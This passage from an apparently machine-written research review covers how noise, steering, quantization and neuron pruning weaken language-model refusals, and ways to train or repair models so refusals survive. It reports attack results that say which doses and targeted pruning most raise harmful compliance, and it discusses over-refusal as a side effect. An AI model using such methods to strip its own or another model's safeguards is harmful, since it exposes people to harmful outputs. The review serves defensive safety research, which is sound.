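| Default character | Under heavy noise, two Ouro models mostly skipped their reasoning and opened with a short refusal, though scoring exaggerated the change. | With still more noise, Ouro models wrote about topics unrelated to the prompt. |
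| Rewarded habits | Quantization lengthened reasoning much more clearly than ordinary chat answers. | Random directions moved Qwen3-14B away from the user's view. |
| Fragility | Random directions made two models comply with about 4% of harmful requests, with little loss of knowledge in the one tested for it. | In Llama 3.1 8B, early injections pushed answers towards "yes" even on well-known facts. |

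Several of these findings fit more than one explanation. Models could reason for longer because training rewarded checking answers, or because disturbance easily disrupts their decision about when to stop. Qwen3-14B's shift away from the user's view is evidence against a habit of agreeing that gets stronger under disturbance, but it would fit a habit of agreeing that disturbance easily weakens.

Kaya's experiment on rounding errors is hard to explain with any of the four accounts. Reversing the sign of the errors reversed the change in harmful compliance, and random errors of the same size had almost no average effect. If the models had been returning to base rates, a character or a habit, both signs should have changed compliance in the same direction. Fragility is consistent with particular errors mattering more than others, but it doesn't predict whether they will raise or lower compliance.

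### The same disturbance at every stage of training

Comparing finished models can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in data, architecture and training. A better experiment would be to apply the same disturbances to successive checkpoints of one open model. OLMo 3 7B is a good candidate, since its developers have published its training data and checkpoints from pretraining through each stage of post-training.

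Comparing checkpoints first requires a comparable dose at each one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set each dose as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream in the model being steered, because that length changes a lot during pretraining. Researchers could do the same with random directions, adding each one with both signs at the same layers of every checkpoint, along with fresh noise of the same relative size.

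Doses of equal length may still disrupt some checkpoints more than others. Fornasiere and colleagues handled this by finding a separate range of doses for each stage of Olmo. That is sensible for comparing reports of a disturbance, but it could hide the effect at issue here, because an easily disrupted checkpoint would receive a smaller dose. The experiment should therefore run once with doses matched by length and once with doses matched by how much they change predictions on unrelated text.

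The test questions would come from the earlier sections and include yes-or-no questions in mirrored pairs, prompts from users who are right and users who are wrong, harmful and harmless requests, and questions about familiar and unfamiliar names. Free writing would show changes in length and repetition. Base models aren't trained to use a chat format, so the test would need to give each checkpoint the questions both as plain text and in that format. Yao and colleagues did this and found that the format neither created nor removed the behaviours they studied.

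The four explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | What should happen across checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Base rates | Each checkpoint drifts towards its own uninformed answers, which change when the training data changes. |
| Default character | Activations drift towards the Assistant end of the axis, but only after post-training begins. |
| Rewarded habits | A behaviour starts to grow under disturbance at the stage that rewards it, mostly on prompts like the rewarded ones. |
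| Fragility | Behaviours with small margins fail first at every stage, and answers with equal margins fail about equally often. |

Suppose that on questions with no known answer, such as whether a hidden coin landed on heads, the base model says "yes" 50% of the time and the finished model 10%. If the finished model falls back on its own usual rate when disturbed, the rate should stay near 10%. If the disturbance undoes the later training, the rate should rise towards 50%. If the disturbance strengthens a habit of saying "no", the rate should fall below 10%.

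Checkpoints differ in the margins by which they favor their answers, so comparisons between them should account for this. Yao and colleagues sorted questions into five groups by margin and compared models at equal margins. The same method would show whether a later checkpoint is more fragile in general or just has smaller margins on the chosen questions.

Even this comparison wouldn't fully separate base rates from rewarded habits, because training that rewards "no" also makes "no" the best blind answer. Researchers could separate them further by training two copies of a model from the same checkpoint. One copy would learn to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and the other would see the same number of those replies on random questions, as in the Llama 2 experiment. If only the first copy gives that reply more often when disturbed, the default comes from what it learned about unfamiliar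 questions. If both do, the reply's frequency in training is enough to explain the default. If neither does, internal damage probably doesn't affect the model the way an unfamiliar question does.

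## Can a disturbed model be made to fail safely?

Current evidence suggests that a disturbed model can only partly be made to fail safely. None of the behaviours that disturbed models drift towards would work as a fail-safe by itself. Training can make refusals survive much larger disturbances, but the researchers who did this reported little about how often the trained models refuse harmless requests. For now, much of the protection has to come from the software around the model and from tests before release.

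### What a fail-safe would need

A fail-safe design leaves a machine in a safe state when a fault occurs. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so if a hose bursts, the pressure drops and the train stops without anyone having to detect the fault first. A stopped train is usually safe, the driver can see that it has stopped, and hoses rarely burst.

A disturbed language model would need a behaviour with similar properties. The behaviour must start while the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It must suit the situation, and users or monitoring software must be able to see it. It also must not happen often when nothing is wrong. The behaviours from the earlier sections do poorly by these standards:

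| Behaviour | Does it start early enough? | Is it safe? | Can others see it? | Is it rare without a disturbance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | No consistent rise | Only if the user is right | Not from the answer alone | No |
| Refusal | It often fades instead | For harmful requests, but not for half-finished tasks | Usually | Depends on the model |
| Invention | Sometimes | No | Only by checking the facts | No |
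| Longer output | Under heavy quantization | Not by itself | Yes | No, since hard problems also take longer |

Longer output is more useful as a warning sign, because software can count tokens and stop a response that is far longer than normal. Refusal is the only one of the four that prevents harm directly, but a disturbed model can stop refusing while still writing well.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, tested shortcuts that speed up models by computing activations less exactly. One shortcut sets the smallest activations to zero. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 520 harmful requests:

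| Activations set to zero | Approximate dose | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.05 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.02 | 8.05 | 5.0% |
| 25% | 0.09 | 8.09 | 28.9% |
| 50% | 0.27 | 8.57 | 57.1% |
| 90% | 0.74 | 206.47 | 0.0% |

The doses follow from the normal distribution the study gives for the activations entering each feed-forward sublayer. A fail-safe would make the model refuse more as the damage grew. In the study, refusals collapsed while perplexity barely changed, and harmful answers disappeared only when the model could no longer write properly.

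Random noise had a similar effect in all ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested. At each model's worst noise level, 37% to 88% of answers were harmful. In Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 1.3% to 56.7%, while perplexity rose only from 7.84 to 7.91.

These losses are far larger than the roughly 4% that random directions caused in earlier experiments. Much of the difference is probably because the noise entered every layer instead of one and the researchers searched for the worst noise level. The scoring method also affects the results. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added activation noise to Llama 3 8B and scored the same answers in several ways. A classifier trained to recognize harmful answers flagged 10.7% of answers without noise and at most 25.7% with it. At the highest noise level it flagged 23.3%, but a search for refusal phrases counted 56% as harmful. Many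 of those answers were probably broken text. Perplexity had nearly doubled at the noise level where the classifier flagged the most answers, so refusals and fluency declined together in this model.

### When stopping is dangerous

Refusing a question in a chat usually changes nothing outside the conversation, but an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, may already have changed something by the time it refuses.

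Suppose an agent is replacing the password that a shop's website uses to reach its database. It sets a new password in the database, which disables the old one, and then has to enter the new password in the website's settings. Stopping is safe before the first step, but if the agent refuses to continue after it, the website stops working. The safe action is then to finish the job or restore the old password, and a disturbed model may be a poor judge of which to do.

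Developers can avoid relying on the model's judgement by making it safe to stop at any point. In this example, the database could accept both passwords until the website has connected with the new one. Many databases offer a general version called a transaction, which applies either all of a group of changes or none. Like the train's brake, a transaction works even if nobody notices that something has gone wrong. It can't reverse a payment or unsend an email, though, so an agent should leave such steps until last, ideally after a separate check.

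Refusals are also harder to notice when another program receives them. A script that asks a model to summarize 10,000 customer complaints may store "I can't help with that" as one of the summaries.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

A model could also fail safely by correcting itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that one large model sometimes does this even while the disturbance continues.

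They tested five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on 38 practical questions such as how to calculate a probability. They added a vector for an unrelated concept to the residual stream at every token of the answer. They set the strength for each concept so that a model's first attempts would average about 30 out of 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku divided each answer into attempts, with a new one wherever the answer explicitly began again, for example with "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt. An answer counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

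Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and recovered in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts helped. In one answer, a vector for body positions turned an explanation of probability into a discussion of standing and sitting. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its score rose from 0 to 75, although the second attempt included an irrelevant law of optics. The four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1% of answers, but they also differ from the largest model in architecture or training, so size may not explain the gap.

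Readers can see these restarts, and none occurred in 7,892 answers without steering. Both are useful properties in a fail-safe, but restarts are far too rare to rely on. The count does miss silent recoveries, in which a model drifts back to the question without announcing it. Recovery was most common at steering strengths slightly below the calibrated one, and stronger steering led to repetitive text instead.

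McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the components responsible by comparing the model's activations on answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. They found 26 features. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features that were similarly active did not reduce recoveries, so the 26 features do contribute, but the recovery rate without them was still nearly three-quarters of the original.

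The off-topic text may be the main trigger for a restart. When the researchers gave the off-topic opening of a steered answer to an undisturbed copy of the model, the copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts helped. The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of those restarts helped. So the model doesn't need to detect the vector to recover, and the vector mostly hinders recovery. If so, some errors may go uncorrected, because while an answer about body positions is obviously off topic, an invented date or a fluent answer to a harmful request may contain nothing to prompt a restart.

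What happens after a restart is less clear. When the researchers scored how well steered text stayed on topic, it scored 8.7 with no helpful opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. However, they took the corrections from answers that had recovered. If that means answers whose later text had already scored well, the selection would raise the 54.5, and the unexplained share may be smaller than they estimate.

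Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training a smaller Llama on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed the same. Nobody has tested whether models also recover when steered towards harmful content. If they resist steering in general, they may also resist vectors that developers add to make them safer.

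### Why self-repair doesn't protect refusals

Other forms of recovery aren't visible in the text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers remove an attention layer while a model recalls a fact, another attention layer often contributes more and partly compensates. Earlier work had found similar "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small. This compensation is surprising because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so it isn't obvious why training would prepare it for that.

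*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair in logits. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, or 60% of the head's direct contribution. The result can also be negative, when later components work worse without the head and the logit falls by more than the head directly contributed.

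A model may stop refusing even if it repairs most of the damage to a prediction. Suppose it favours starting with "I can't" over "Sure" by 1 logit, and one component contributes 3 logits to that lead. If someone removes the component and the rest of the network makes up 60% of the loss, the lead still falls by 1.2 logits, to −0.2, so the model now favours "Sure".

Self-repair may also not favour refusal. "Sure" is as natural a way to start an answer as "I can't", so components that restore fluent text can work equally well after either. If a disturbance removes a refusal, self-repair could then make the failure more dangerous by keeping the harmful answer coherent.

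Recent pruning attacks show that self-repair gives little protection. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that find and remove the neurons that matter most for safety. Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 14 of 313 requests before the attacks and to 279 after the most aggressive one. Removing the same number of random neurons would probably do much less damage, so these figures measure what an attacker can achieve rather than the effect of ordinary wear or rounding.

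### Training with the disturbance switched on

If self-repair doesn't protect refusals, developers can train a model to refuse while something disturbs it. Latent adversarial training, which researchers were using by 2024, looks for the worst disturbance of a limited size:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, δ) ].

Here *L* is the loss for failing to refuse a harmful request, θ is the model's weights, and δ is a change to its activations with length at most ε. The inner step finds the change that weakens refusal most, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes a related method for text. It collects half-written harmful answers, picks the one that most encourages the model to continue, and trains the model to start refusing again from that point.

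Zhang and colleagues used random noise instead of searching for the worst-case disturbance. During preference training (DPO), they added noise only to the early layers, usually the first four or five, because noise there had weakened refusals most. They also added a loss term that keeps the activations for different harmful prompts similar, since noise had scattered these activations among those for harmless prompts.

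Xie and colleagues trained models to refuse without the neurons they normally rely on. They scored each neuron by estimating how much the refusal loss would rise if its activation *a* were set to zero, which is roughly −a·∂L/∂a. They switched off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons throughout training and applied dropout to 15% of the rest, so that refusal wouldn't come to depend on another small group. All the neurons were active again in the finished model.

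Liu and colleagues disturbed the weights. After 100 steps of ordinary safety training, they ran a short second stage that compares the loss *f* after two opposite random changes to the weights and moves the weights towards the better one:

g = [ f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv) ] / 2β · v,

where *v* is a random direction, β sets the size of the change, and each step moves the weights against *g*. This approximately minimizes the average loss in a neighbourhood of the current weights, which should favour refusals that survive small changes. It added about 13% to the training time.

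The results below give the share of harmful answers under disturbance for one model from each study:

| Model and disturbance | Before extra training | After ordinary safety training | After training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, activation noise | 69% | 62% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, refusal neurons removed | 89% | 78% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B, activation noise | 26% | 21% | 20% |

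In the first two rows, ordinary safety training barely helps once the disturbance is present, while training with the disturbance helps a great deal. The effect is much weaker in the third row, perhaps because Liu and colleagues trained with changes to the weights but tested with noise in the activations. Their training worked better against 4-bit rounding of the weights, which added 10.3 points to the rate of harmful answers before training and only 2 afterwards. However, ordinary safety training accounted for nearly all of that improvement.

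The amount of noise used in training also seems to matter a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues trained with noise just 10% larger than each model's most harmful level, between 22% and 62% of answers were still harmful, compared with about 1% or less when they trained at that level. Their explanation of the method doesn't account for such a sharp difference. The larger noise may have damaged the model's text so much that the model learned little from the examples. The finished models did resist noise both weaker and stronger than they had trained with, so the narrow range of effective noise levels applies only to training.

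A model that refused every request would get a perfect score in the table, so any loss of usefulness matters as much as the gains. Zhang and colleagues reported perplexity, and Liu and colleagues reported perplexity and test accuracy, which fell from 67.8% to 66.6%. In the main results from Xie and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 73.6% to 80.7%. None of these measures would show whether a model had started to refuse harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a process on a computer. This side effect is likely, because training a model to refuse harmful prompts can also make it refuse similar harmless ones. The experiments should be repeated with such harmless prompts, with and without the disturbance.

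Changing the architecture might also help. The looped models that re-read the prompt at every pass kept working under extreme noise, although the noise was never applied to the prompt.

### Choosing the rounding errors

Quantization is another option, because the developer can choose which rounding errors to make. Kaya's experiments suggested that the effect on refusals depends more on which errors are made than on their size. If so, developers could look for errors that leave refusals unchanged or even strengthen them.

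Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, used quantization to restore refusals in models that had lost them through fine-tuning. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to separate the activations of harmful and harmless prompts in the original, safer model. They then adjusted the quantization settings to keep activations for harmless prompts close to their old values and move activations for harmful prompts further into the harmful side of the classifier. In Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on data that was up to 20% harmful, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 37% to 8%, and accuracy on general knowledge questions fell by only 0.7 points. They quantized to 8 bits, so this doesn't show that the method works with the coarser rounding that causes most problems. The method could also increase over-refusal, because the same quantization settings apply to every prompt and may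 also move the activations of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Another approach, used in *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is to repair a model after quantization. The method gives the same prompts to the original model and its quantized copy, then trains the copy to prefer the original's answers. The original usually answers harmless prompts, so this should limit over-refusal. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B, the repair took 1.2 hours of GPU time and lowered the rate of harmful answers from 42.2% to 1.8%. The original model's rate was 0.3%. The 4-bit version had also been fine-tuned on ordinary chats, so rounding alone may not have caused the initial loss of safety. At 2 bits, 12.4% of answers were still harmful after the repair.

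Chen and colleagues describe their method as changing only the weights that are critical for safety, but the 1.8% result required updating 60% of the weights. When they updated 20%, the rate was 13.9%. This fits the other evidence that refusal doesn't depend on a few isolated components.

A gentler method, which needs no harmful prompts, pulls the quantized model's predictions towards the finished chat model's and away from the base model's. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6% on a test of safety knowledge before quantization. With 4-bit weights and activations, it scored 60.1% using this method and 57.5% using the best alternative. For Qwen2 7B, the method beat the best alternative by only 0.3 points. The test measures whether a model picks the right answer to questions about safety, so the gain may not carry over to refusals.

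### What false alarms would cost

Some models can detect noise in their own activations, so a developer might train one to refuse whenever it detects a disturbance. The problem is that disturbances are usually rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is disturbed, the model detects 95% of disturbances, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of normal runs. In 100,000 runs:

| | Runs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed | 100 | 95 |
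| Normal | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

About 98% of the refusals (4,995 of 5,090) would be unnecessary, and five disturbed runs would still go undetected. For half of the refusals to be justified, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 0.1%.

Requiring several detectors to go off before the model refuses helps only if their errors are independent. With two independent detectors of this quality, 73% of the refusals would be unnecessary, and with three, about 13%. But an unusual prompt that sets off one detector may well set off the others.

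False alarms would be much less of a problem if the system responded to an alarm by running the request again on different hardware instead of refusing it. The 5,090 alarms would then add only about 5% to the total computation, and most users would notice only a short delay. Rerunning works for temporary faults but not for quantization, which disturbs every run in the same way. A quantized model that refused whenever it detected its own rounding errors would refuse nearly everything, so developers have to deal with permanent disturbances before release.

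### What developers can check now

The most useful check is to run the same safety tests on the original model and on every version that users will receive. A quality score isn't enough, because a model can keep its score while refusing far fewer harmful requests. Kaya recommends 8-bit versions where memory allows, because none of the 8-bit versions in that study changed significantly after correction for the number of tests. Finer rounding at 4 bits did not reliably prevent the problem. Using groups of 32 weights instead of 64 still raised Qwen2.5-3B's harmful compliance by 4.1 points, and keeping some layers at 6 bits raised it by 8.0 points.

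The tests should include plain harmful requests, jailbreak prompts, replies that start from a supplied compliant opening, and harmless requests that sound alarming. Leaving out any of these can hide a problem. Qwen2.5-3B's shift appeared only when Kaya supplied the opening, and Llama-3.2-3B's appeared only when the model wrote its own opening.

Small test sets are not enough. In Kaya's forced-start test, 4-bit rounding changed the label on about 18% of replies in two of the three models, often in opposite directions. With that much variation, the 95% interval for the change in the overall rate is about ±8 points with 100 prompts and ±4 points with 400. People should also read a sample of the replies and count broken text separately from refusals. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge model labeled an estimated 21% of replies harmful, compared with 38% under Kaya's own labels.

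Developers who expect noise or plan to use steering should test several doses, because an intermediate dose is often the most dangerous. Someone who tested Llama 3.1 8B only with 90% of its activations set to zero would have found almost no harmful answers and missed that 57% of answers were harmful at a lower dose.

They should also test many random disturbances at each dose. Kaya's six random versions of Llama-3.2-3B's rounding error changed its compliance with jailbreak prompts by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so testing only one could have suggested a large effect in either direction. Small samples can also miss rare failures. If one random direction in ten causes a serious problem, testing five directions will miss it 59% of the time, and testing 30 will miss it about 4% of the time.

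Developers can test an agent by interrupting a task after each step and checking whether the system still works. This doesn't require access to the model's activations, and it covers refusals, crashes and endless reasoning.
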